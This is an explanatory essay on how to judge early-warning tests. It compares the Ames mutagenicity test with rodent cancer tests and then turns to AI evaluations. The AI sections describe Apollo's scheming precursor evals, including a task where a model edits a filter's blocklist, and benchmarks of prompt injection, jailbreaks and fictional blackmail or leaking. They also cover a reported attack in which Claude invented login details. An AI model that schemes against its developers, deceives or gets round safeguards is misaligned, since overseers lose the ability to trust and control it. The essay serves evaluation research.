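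In the flame-retardant case, manufacturers had begun adding Tris to children's sleepwear to meet federal flammability rules from 1973. Arlene Blum and Ames showed that Tris causes mutations in bacteria. In 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, cited their finding when it asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require labels on the clothes. The commission banned the sale of the treated clothes in April 1977, after receiving preliminary results from cancer tests in animals. This was a good use of a quick test because its positive result drew attention to a chemical that children were wearing, and the slower animal tests then supported the ban.

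Lawmakers hoped to use such tests more widely. In the debates over the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, speakers cited quick mutation tests as evidence that industry could screen tens of thousands of chemicals. Trade associations later stopped the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from requiring specific tests for most of those chemicals, though the agency did require them for pesticides.

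Ames spent the first few years after introducing the test making the bacteria more sensitive. Once regulators began to adopt the test, toxicologists standardized the strains and the procedure. This made results from different laboratories easier to compare, but any further improvement required changing a protocol that many companies and agencies shared.

### From 90% to 60%

The 1975 figure comes from *Detection of carcinogens as mutagens in the Salmonella/microsome test*, which covered about 300 chemicals. The test was positive for 156 of 174 carcinogens (90%) and for few of the non-carcinogens. The paper included results from other groups, but everyone who wrote it belonged to Ames's laboratory, so a sceptic might have suspected them of being too generous to their own test.

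A blind study soon produced almost the same figures. *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens* (Purchase, Longstaff and colleagues, 1978) describes how toxicologists at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) tested 120 coded chemicals without knowing which ones were carcinogens. They tested each chemical once and let wrong results stand. Vinyl chloride, for example, counted as a miss even though the same laboratory reliably got a positive result when it tested the chemical as a gas. The Ames test still flagged 53 of 58 carcinogens (91%) and cleared 58 of 62 non-carcinogens (94%). It also told apart all eight pairs of closely related chemicals in which one causes cancer and the other doesn't.

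The National Toxicology Program, a US government programme, then released rodent cancer results for many chemicals that nobody had yet used to evaluate quick tests. It had run mutation tests on the same chemicals at the same time. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (Tennant et al., *Science*, 1987) compared the results for 73 of them. The Ames test agreed with the rodent test for about 60% of the chemicals, the low end of the 60 to 70% usually quoted, and the three tests on mammalian cells did no better.

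The 90% from 1975 is a sensitivity, whereas the 60% is a concordance, the share of all chemicals on which the two tests agree ((a + d) ÷ (a + b + c + d)). Concordance was 89% for the 283 chemicals that Cooper and colleagues analysed, so it still fell by almost 30 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, since the 95% confidence interval for 60% of 73 chemicals runs from about 48% to 72%.

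A different mix of carcinogens and non-carcinogens can't explain the drop either. If sensitivity had stayed at 90% and specificity at 87%, concordance would have been between 87% and 90% whatever the mix. The Ames test must have performed worse on the new chemicals. Many of them caused mutations but not cancer in rodents, and others caused cancer without causing mutations.

The most likely reason is how researchers had picked the earlier chemicals. When the National Cancer Institute began comparing mutation tests, it chose 103 compounds to cover the major known groups of carcinogens, such as alkylating agents and aromatic amines. Many chemicals in these groups damage DNA, which is what the Ames test detects. In the ICI study, 49 of the 58 carcinogens came from three such groups, while 40 of the 62 non-carcinogens came from a miscellaneous group that included caffeine, cholesterol and vitamin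 B12. Telling a nitrogen mustard from vitamin B12 is much easier than sorting ordinary industrial chemicals into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. The eight matched pairs were a harder challenge, but most also came from well-studied families.

The government's rodent programme, by contrast, tested pesticides and other chemicals it suspected for its own reasons, whether or not they suited a mutation test. Some carcinogens, such as DDE, a breakdown product of the pesticide DDT, don't cause mutations, so even a perfect mutation test would miss them. The ICI study partly avoided this problem through its definitions. It classed DDT, dieldrin and phenobarbital as non-carcinogens because they only increased tumours that are common in mice, so the Ames test's negative results for all three counted as correct. If the study had classed them as carcinogens, the test's sensitivity would have been 87%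 instead of 91%.

Coding the chemicals couldn't correct for which ones the study included. Purchase and colleagues saw this risk and warned against applying their figures to chemicals of a new structural type.

Combining tests helped less than toxicologists had hoped. In the ICI study, the Ames test and a cell test together caught 56 of the 58 carcinogens and wrongly flagged 6 of the 62 non-carcinogens. When the researchers used all six tests, 44 of the non-carcinogens tested positive at least once. Tennant and his colleagues found that their four tests tended to flag the same chemicals, and that no combination was much better than the Ames test alone. Many agencies were asking for both a bacterial test and a mammalian one, but the second test added little information.

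### What accuracy would be enough?

A committee of an international scientists' commission on mutagens collected the published estimates of the Ames test's accuracy. Sensitivity ranged from about 50% to 90%, specificity from 50% to 93%, and positive predictive value from 65% to 95%. The worked example at the start of this section uses the highest sensitivity and specificity. A test with the lowest of both would be no better than chance. The committee attributed the spread to many factors, including the choice of chemicals, and did not try to decide which estimates were right. It still considered the Ames test the only fully established test of the ten it examined.

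Frederick de Serres, who chaired the US committee that compared tests, had pointed out at a meeting in 1974 that nobody had agreed how accurate a test must be before legislation could rely on it. He asked whether a test would be acceptable if it flagged 85% of carcinogens and 10% of non-carcinogens.

The answer depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common the danger is. Suppose that missing a dangerous item does 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Restricting an item is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If one item in ten is dangerous, an item that tests negative on de Serres's hypothetical test has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, so the test can clear items for use. If half of them are dangerous, that chance is about 14%, so every item would need restricting whatever its result, and the test would be pointless.

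About a decade after his paper, Tennant said that people had overreacted to it. He thought a chemical that tested positive was still likely to cause cancer in animals, and that no other quick test did better. *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*, a 2010 review, largely supports him. It reports that in mixed groups of chemicals, a positive result is a more reliable sign that a chemical causes cancer in rodents than a negative result is that it doesn't. A negative result rules out at most one route to cancer, and the review says there is no reliable way to assess the chemicals that test negative.

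*Mutagenicity of carcinogenic heterocyclic amines in Salmonella typhimurium YG strains*, from 2021, still cites high figures for the Ames test. It reports that 70 to 90% of carcinogens test positive, according to validation studies of more than 2,000 chemicals, and says this is why the test has an OECD guideline. These figures measure sensitivity, so they don't show how many harmless chemicals also test positive. The paper also reports that a large database showed no relationship between chemicals' potency in the test, which varies about a millionfold, and their potency as carcinogens. Researchers had expected the strongest mutagens to be the strongest carcinogens.

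Regulators kept the test but changed what they concluded from it. They now use mutation results to help judge whether a chemical that causes tumours in animals might also cause them in people. In 2005 the EPA added an extra safety factor to protect children from carcinogens that cause mutations.

### A back-test of early-warning tests

AI evaluators have a similar problem with early-warning tests, which look for a simpler skill that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such a test works only if the simpler skill exists and evaluators detect it in time. The dangerous skill might follow the simpler one before the next round of testing, or the same advance might produce both at once.

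A back-test checks such assumptions against models that already exist. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a back-test of the organisation's own tests. In May 2024 Apollo designed early-warning tests for scheming, in which a model works deceptively against its developers or users to pursue a goal. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o used an assessment based on these tests that year. In December 2024 Apollo published tests that measured scheming more directly, so it could check whether the first set would have predicted results on the second.

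The early-warning tests checked whether a model could reason about its own situation and about what other people know. In one, the model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter kept garbling the word. The model had to notice this and remove the word from the filter's blocklist. In another, it ordered supplies for the user's gender-reveal party and had to delete the emails that would spoil the surprise for the user. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones.

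Apollo ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models. It then looked for pairs of thresholds that could give warning of scheming. One example is the rule that no model scores above 0.1 on the scheming tests without first reaching 0.3 on the early-warning tests. A model that exceeded the scheming threshold without reaching the early-warning threshold was a miss (cell c in the two-by-two table). Apollo tried ten thresholds for each set of tests, making 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that the rule was almost bound to hold. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

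The easy versions were somewhat useful as predictors, while the hard versions were neutral or misleading. Apollo attributes this to many of the hard tasks depending on a single unexpected insight. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't check whether something was changing their output, and scored 0 on the filter task. The hard versions therefore mostly measured whether a model happened to notice one thing, rather than being the more demanding check a test designer might expect.

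The early-warning scores also correlated strongly with models' general ability (0.82), whereas the scheming scores correlated more weakly (0.41), and that correlation was not statistically significant. This suggests that the early-warning tests measured general ability more than anything specific to scheming. According to Apollo, the correlations also differ because its scheming tests partly measure what a model is inclined to do, as well as what it can do.

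Apollo called its analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warned against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests. It considered both sets flawed, and noted that predictions made at the time would have been worse because they would have lacked the benefit of hindsight. The analysis also checked predictions against another Apollo test instead of scheming in real use, and it covered only 22 models. Even so, the result is good evidence against relying on these particular tests, which had seemed reasonable enough to inform a major company's safety report. Apollo recommends testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, which is easier for scheming in a simulated office than for making a pathogen.

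### Later comparisons with outside outcomes

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a related check on tests of how safely AI agents behave. The researchers ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models. They compared the three with broad coverage against other outcomes, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

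The clearest relationship was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, work on models. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. None of the three benchmarks clearly predicted whether a model would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

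With seven models, those better at recognising safe records in R-Judge seemed to behave worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

### How a scoring rule can reward a useless test

Wang and colleagues also found that a model with no judgement could score well on R-Judge's headline measure, F1, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. In the letters of the two-by-two table, F1 is 2a ÷ (2a + b + c). The formula omits cell d, so a model gets no direct credit for recognising safe records as safe.

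R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a = 301, b = 270 and c = 0, for an F1 of 602 ÷ 872, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, yet its published results also imply an F1 of about 0.70. Someone using F1 to choose a model to monitor other AI agents would see almost no difference between the two, though Llama would flag nearly everything as unsafe.

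The problem gets worse as the share of unsafe records in a test set rises. If 90% of the records were unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.95. Simple accuracy has the opposite weakness. If only 10% of the records are unsafe, a program that calls everything safe is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives both programs 0.5. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

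### Running a back-test today

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a set of short hacking exercises predicts which models can break into a simulated company network without help. The exercises cost much less to run than the simulation, so the evaluator hopes to skip the simulation for models that score low on them.

1. Write down the claim and both cut-offs before looking at any results. The claim might be that a model solving fewer than 30% of the exercises won't complete the break-in in ten attempts. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before analysing 12 benchmarks, and then reported that two had failed.

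2. Choose the models without regard to how they score on the exercises. They should come from several developers and include many of middling ability, since a comparison of only the weakest and strongest models would repeat the mistake of comparing nitrogen mustard with vitamin B12. Several settings of one model shouldn't count as several models.

3. Put equal effort into elicitation on both tests. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting one kind of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% when another team gave it better supporting software. If the evaluator used such software only in the simulation, capable models would look as though the exercises had missed them. The people scoring one test shouldn't know the results of the other.

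4. Fill in the two-by-two table and calculate the uncertainty. Say that 12 of 40 models complete the break-in, and that the exercises flag 9 of those 12 and 7 of the other 28. Sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, but with only 12 capable models, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 43% to 95%. To show that sensitivity is above 90%, the evaluator would need at least 36 capable models and no misses. Running each model 100 times makes its own score more precise but doesn't add any models.

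5. See whether something simpler predicts just as well. The obvious rivals are a general-ability score, the model's release date, and a rule that flags every model. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the 12 benchmarks. If a rule of flagging every model released after a certain month caught 10 of the 12 capable models with the same 7 false alarms, the exercises would have added nothing.

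6. Set the cut-offs using older models and test them on newer ones. Evaluators use early-warning tests on models that don't exist when they choose the cut-off, so a cut-off that fits past models perfectly may still fail. It also helps to try more than one statistical method. Zhu found that several underlying factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark better than one did, but the advantage reversed under a different family of methods.

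7. Recalculate the predictive values for the models that the test will screen next. Among the 40 models, 3 of the 24 that the exercises cleared could complete the break-in, so a negative result was wrong 12.5% of the time. If half of the next generation can do it, a negative result will be wrong 25% of the time, even if sensitivity and specificity don't change.

8. Read the transcripts of every miss and publish them with the counts, unless they would help an attacker. A model may have failed the exercises because it lacked the skill and then found another way into the network, which would mean that the skill isn't a real precursor. Or it may have failed because of a confusing instruction, which the evaluator can fix before running the back-test again on models that played no part in finding the fault.

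## Judging a test when the harm itself cannot be observed

A back-test needs chemicals or models whose danger is already known. Evaluators may not dose people to confirm that a chemical causes cancer, or wait for an epidemic to confirm that a model is dangerous, so they check each test against another test. In toxicology, the most important of these reference tests is the two-year cancer test in rats and mice, against which toxicologists judge the Ames test and competing tests.

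### The two-year rodent cancer test

A laboratory begins with shorter studies to find the maximum tolerated dose, the most that animals can take without dying early, losing more than a tenth of their weight or showing obvious signs of poisoning. It then takes groups of 50 to 100 males and females from each of two species, usually rats and mice, and starts dosing them when they are five or six weeks old. The treated groups usually receive the maximum tolerated dose or half of it, and a control group receives none. After two years the laboratory kills the surviving animals, and pathologists compare the number of tumours they find with the number that the species normally develops.

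The test became the reference partly because earlier animal studies were inconsistent. Researchers used different species and designs, and a substance that caused tumours in one animal might not in another. Toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration published a standard protocol in 1955, and the National Cancer Institute refined it. By 1974 the institute was testing 500 chemicals, most of them this way. The Food and Drug Administration later defined a carcinogen as a substance that increases malignant tumours in experimental animals. Under that definition, a properly run test can't be wrong about whether a chemical is a carcinogen. The definition gave regulators a basis for action, but it didn't establish whether the chemical causes cancer in people.

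The evidence on that question is thin. The science journalist Luther Carter wrote in 1979 that agencies trusted positive results because virtually all known human carcinogens also cause cancer in test animals. A later estimate put the share at 84%. Both estimates cover few chemicals, since direct observation of people had identified fewer than two dozen carcinogens. If the 84% meant 21 out of 25, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 95%. The known human carcinogens are also unusual. Most were discovered because heavily exposed workers developed a lot of cancer, as in aniline dye plants, and rodent tests may be worse at detecting weaker carcinogens.

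The 84% is an estimate of sensitivity, and nobody has a comparable estimate of specificity. To calculate one, researchers would need a list of chemicals known not to cause cancer in people, and it is very hard to show that a chemical never does. Attempts to make the rodent test detect more human carcinogens have also made it flag more chemicals that are probably harmless, but without such a list nobody can measure how much those attempts have reduced its specificity.

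### High doses and disagreeing rodents

Laboratories often give animals in these tests hundreds of times the dose that people encounter, because cancer is rare at ordinary doses. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to one exposed person in 10,000. If 100 rats had the same risk, a laboratory would have a 99% chance of seeing no extra tumours, and it would need tens of thousands of rats to measure the effect.

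In 1990 Bruce Ames and his co-worker Lois Gold objected that about half of the chemicals tested this way came out positive, natural ones as well as synthetic. They blamed the near-toxic doses, which injure tissue and give the cells that divide to repair it more chances to mutate. If Ames and Gold were right, many positive results would be false alarms at the doses people encounter. Industry-funded groups pushed the same criticism to resist regulation, which is a reason to examine it closely but doesn't make it wrong. However, the government's programme picked many chemicals that it already suspected, so a positive rate of one half isn't obviously too high. Ames also came to doubt that chemicals which don't cause mutations in bacteria cause human cancer at all, so he was using bacterial tests to question the animal test that researchers had used to check his own.

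Comparing two species is one of the few checks available. Rats and mice are much closer to each other than either is to a person, so a result that doesn't carry over from rats to mice gives little reason to think it carries over to people. Karmaus and colleagues cite two analyses of how often rat and mouse results match on whether a chemical causes cancer. They matched for 36% of 313 chemicals in one analysis and 74% of 379 in the other.

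A difference in counting could produce a gap that large. Suppose that of 100 chemicals, 15 cause tumours in both species, 26 in only one and 59 in neither. The results for the two species match on 74 of the 100. If an analyst leaves out the 59 chemicals that cause no tumours, the results match on 15 of the remaining 41, or 37%. The two analyses may not have differed in this way, but readers need to know which cases an analyst counted to interpret any figure for agreement.

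The rodent test can detect carcinogens that act in ways nobody has thought of, whereas a quicker test detects only the mechanism its designers had in mind, such as damage to DNA. This advantage helps explain why the rodent test has stayed in use for so long, although drug regulators now accept an overall judgement of other evidence instead of some rat studies.

### Errors in a chain of tests

When toxicologists use a cell test to predict results in rats, and rats to predict effects in people, multiplying the two accuracies can misstate how well the cell test predicts effects in people, as the toxicologist David Brusick explained in 1988. The two tests may be wrong about different chemicals, so some cell-test results that disagree with the rodent results will be right about people.

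Of 100 chemicals that cause cancer in people, rodent tests flag 84, and a cell test flags 60% of those 84, or about 50. The cell test's true sensitivity equals the product of the two percentages, about 50%, only if it misses all 16 carcinogens that the rodent tests miss. If it catches all 16, its sensitivity is about 66%. Someone who has only the rodent results can't tell where in that range the true figure lies, because the validation study counts those 16 chemicals as harmless.

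The study would also count each of those extra catches as a false alarm. A laboratory that adjusted its cell test to eliminate them would improve the test's score against the rodent results but make it worse at protecting people. The range of possible totals widens quickly as the reference standard gets worse. If rodents caught only 60 of the 100, and the cell test caught 60% of those, the cell test's total could be anywhere from 36 to 76.

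Tests of biological risk from AI form a longer chain of predictions. A company uses a question set to predict whether a model helps people write a workable plan. It uses the plan to predict whether they would succeed in a laboratory with a harmless virus, and the laboratory result to predict whether someone could obtain and spread a dangerous one. No experiment can check the last prediction. Here too, a model that does badly at one step may not do badly at the next. For example, a model that does badly on virology questions might still be good at spotting contamination in a photograph of a novice's cells.

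*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to choose safe tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions and calculate how similar they are. They would accept a safe task as a proxy only if results on it predict results on other tasks within a set distance of it, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction. This is better than choosing a task because it looks relevant. A quarter is a low threshold, though, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and researchers would still have to assume that the prediction extends to the dangerous task.

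### From question sets to the laboratory

Uplift trials can test the middle of this chain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers the first part, with 57 novices working through eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Novices with AI models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet, which makes them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the experts' 0.222. Ten of the novices answered nearly all the question sets and the other 47 did the coding tasks, so the evidence is narrower than the total of 57 suggests.

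In 2026, Anthropic tested the next part by having 33 PhD-level biologists write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to an AI model scored much higher on average, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, run by the nonprofit Active Site, studied a later step on the path to harm. Over eight weeks, 153 novices each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a stocked laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or teacher. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA into two specified rings, and produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

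| Task | People | Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and computer tasks | 57 novices | Accuracy | about 5% | over 17% |
| Written plans | 33 biologists | Average score | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Keeping cells growing | 153 novices | Share who succeeded | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | The same 153 novices | Share who succeeded | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The advantage from AI shrinks and then disappears as the work gets closer to making a virus. The rows also differ in people and models, so the table can't show how much of the decline comes from the tasks.

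The laboratory trial found some signs that AI helped. The AI group's lead in growing cells could be chance (P = 0.059), but among people who attended nearly every session the lead was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that is not statistically significant. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried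 to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The results also favored AI but were likewise too few to rely on.

Whether 153 people is a small trial depends on the size of effect that matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase in success as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and recommends a 95% chance of detecting it. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, that requires about 53 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Detecting a doubling would take about 320 in each group, even with the more usual 80% chance of detection. Active Site's trial had groups of 76 and 77, so it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not increase these novices' success fivefold, but it was too small to provide good evidence against a doubling.

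A trial that finds no difference between groups can also mean that people didn't need the help. More than half of the internet-only group, working without a teacher, kept human cells alive through three rounds of growth, which specialists had expected novices to find hard. If both groups had succeeded at every task, the trial would have found no effect of AI, but the result would still have been alarming.

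### Two readings of the gap

One reading is that question sets overstate the danger, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

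The trial may instead understate the danger, because it used weak models, brief training and few people. Participants had four hours of instruction in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. In the question-set study, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, scoring 0.605 on one set to the novices' 0.422. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model well. But low use does not by itself explain the gap, because the participants who used AI most were no better at growing cells than the rest.

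The most useful evidence on this dispute comes from individual participants' records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Each participant had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them, which a person can do on a computer.

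In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct fragments. Only 12 finished the task, so poor lab technique looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

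Bad advice from the models explains some of these failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is generous because the people who picked the right fragments were probably more capable to begin with. It also covers only this task, and a new trial would be needed to find out whether novices act on the better advice.

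Both readings are therefore partly right. The models' errors held people back, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that society shouldn't rely on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The results for growing cells support this argument, but the low success rate across all three tasks counts against it, particularly since the participants didn't have to buy materials, equip a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

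Test designers are also trying to make their tests more like laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked for the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues based on the laboratory's decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. This is a company's own benchmark, with one run per task, and the laboratory's choice may not have been the only good one. But it suggests that a model could easily score well on virology questions and still be poor at applying what it knows. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also criticizes older tests for relying on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may lack the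 ambiguity of ordinary results.

Another approach is to test the model on unpublished facts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 private experiments by seven academics. The reference standard is therefore a laboratory result instead of an expert's opinion. The set is small, and predicting an experiment's outcome is very different from carrying out the experiment, but the model can't have memorised the answers.

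### What real attacks can show about hacking tests

Criminals and governments attack computer systems every day, so evaluators of hacking ability can compare test results with real incidents, which evaluators of biological risk lack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. It also found that the model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The attack was consistent with Anthropic's own tests, which had shown models' hacking ability doubling in six months.

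In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skill had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the devices' software. The attacker looked for devices with exposed controls and weak passwords, and moved on when a target was well defended. A test of whether a model can solve the hardest hacking puzzles would not have predicted this harm, which came from doing simple things many times. To predict it, an evaluator would have to measure how much AI reduces the labour in an ordinary attack.

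Incidents like these are strong evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but much weaker evidence about how accurate a test is. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but no company can watch someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and a victim often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. So nobody knows how many models are missing from the two-by-two table's count of dangerous models. A skilled state group might also have carried out the same attack without AI, more slowly and with more staff, so the incident alone doesn't show how much the model added.

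The absence of attacks is harder still to interpret. After rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI tightened its security. If nobody uses the model for a serious attack, the test may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked. A useful comparison would record each model's scores before release, who had access to it and with what safeguards, and how many attacks investigators later traced to it. This would show which tests rank models in roughly the right order, but it wouldn't reliably estimate the tests' sensitivity.

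### Forecasts and threat models

Where there are no trials or incidents, companies and governments ask experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, checked how accurate such opinions are by surveying 77 people before the Active Site results came out: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

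| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest from the result, perhaps because they find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, but this is still a reason to be cautious about treating specialists' ratings of a model as a reference standard.

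Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who replied again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

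These answers are a good record of how much weight informed people put on a trial, especially since they gave them beforehand. But the answers don't establish the risk, because if 2028 passes without an outbreak, the forecaster who put the chance at 0.005% and the one who put it at 1% will both look right. The second round of answers was closer together, but the participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the agreement may be partly imitation.

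A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take and where they would get stuck. It helps evaluators decide which ability to test. The Active Site trial fits one threat model, in which a novice follows known methods. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes two others. In one, AI agents operate biological design software for people who couldn't use it themselves. In the other, the agents let experts try far more designs than before. A null result among novices doing lab work provides almost no evidence about either of these.

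Researchers have done little to test the expert route. According to Turner, OpenAI had two specialists in pandemic science try to get ideas for new biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra, and they found the model poor at combining known concepts into anything new. But they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without special knowledge, so the exercise doesn't show what an expert who pressed harder could get.

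A plausible threat model is easy to write and hard to refute. It can show that a test measures the wrong step, or that an attacker would need an ability the AI model lacks, but not how likely anyone is to take the route it describes. Two competent teams can write threat models that support opposite decisions from the same score, and only evidence about the disputed step can resolve the disagreement.

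### Acting before proof

How much evidence companies and regulators need before they act depends on how burdensome the action is, whether they can reverse it, and whether better evidence could arrive in time.

Suppose the forecasters are right that a fivefold effect on novices would raise the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. The extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion a year in expected damage. Safeguards that removed most of the added risk and cost much less than this would be worthwhile long before anyone could be sure of the effect. The forecasts vary too widely for the $4 billion to be more than an illustration, but anyone who wants to wait for proof should explain which number is too high and by how much.

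Filters on dangerous biology questions impose a fairly small burden, and a company can loosen them later. High scores on question sets are therefore enough to justify them, even if the scores exaggerate what a novice could do. Filters also take months to build. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the Active Site trial recommends developing them before a trial shows they are needed. Using them early gives the company time to reduce their main drawback, which is that they turn away legitimate scientists. Withholding a model from everyone is a far greater burden, so a company or regulator should first want further evidence, such as a clear pattern of attacks or a trial in which the model gave people real help.

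Publishing a model's weights is different because the developer can't take them back. If a later trial shows the model is dangerous, nobody can add filters to the copies people have already downloaded. Here the developer should have to produce evidence of safety, and a trial that finds "no significant difference" isn't enough. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the largest effect they could accept, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Active Site's interval for the core laboratory tasks ends at a 2.62-fold increase, so the mid-2025 models would pass if the limit were a fivefold increase and fail if it were a doubling.

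Better evidence is affordable. The METR account puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, within the $0.4 million to $2.9 million range it gives for building two leading biology question sets. Finding capable staff was harder than finding money, since the project took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out in that time, so a trial for every release is unrealistic. The account proposes a trial about every six months, testing several models in each, because most of the costs are fixed once the participants are in place. Companies would rely on quicker tests in between, which works only if the danger between trials is tolerable and the company can still tighten its safeguards afterwards.

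*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using past trials to estimate how a model's question-set scores relate to how much it helps people. Evaluators could then predict a new model's effect from its scores, and run new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This would eventually connect the question sets to something closer to harm. But with only one large laboratory trial, there is almost no data to estimate the relationship, and a formula fitted to the models of 2025 could fail for models that give better advice or run laboratory equipment themselves.

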